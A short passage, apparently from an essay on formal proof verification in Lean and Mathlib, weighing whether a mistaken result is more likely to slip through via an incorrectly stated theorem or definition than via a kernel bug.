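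The researcher's best chance is probably a wrong statement rather than a kernel bug. A wrong statement would have been hard to hide in the Riemann proof, because the statement was already in Mathlib. But many results need new statements and definitions, and Browning and colleagues found that expert reviewers can miss mistakes in these. The metaprogrammer concedes that the case against the bet barely covers errors in the trusted statement.
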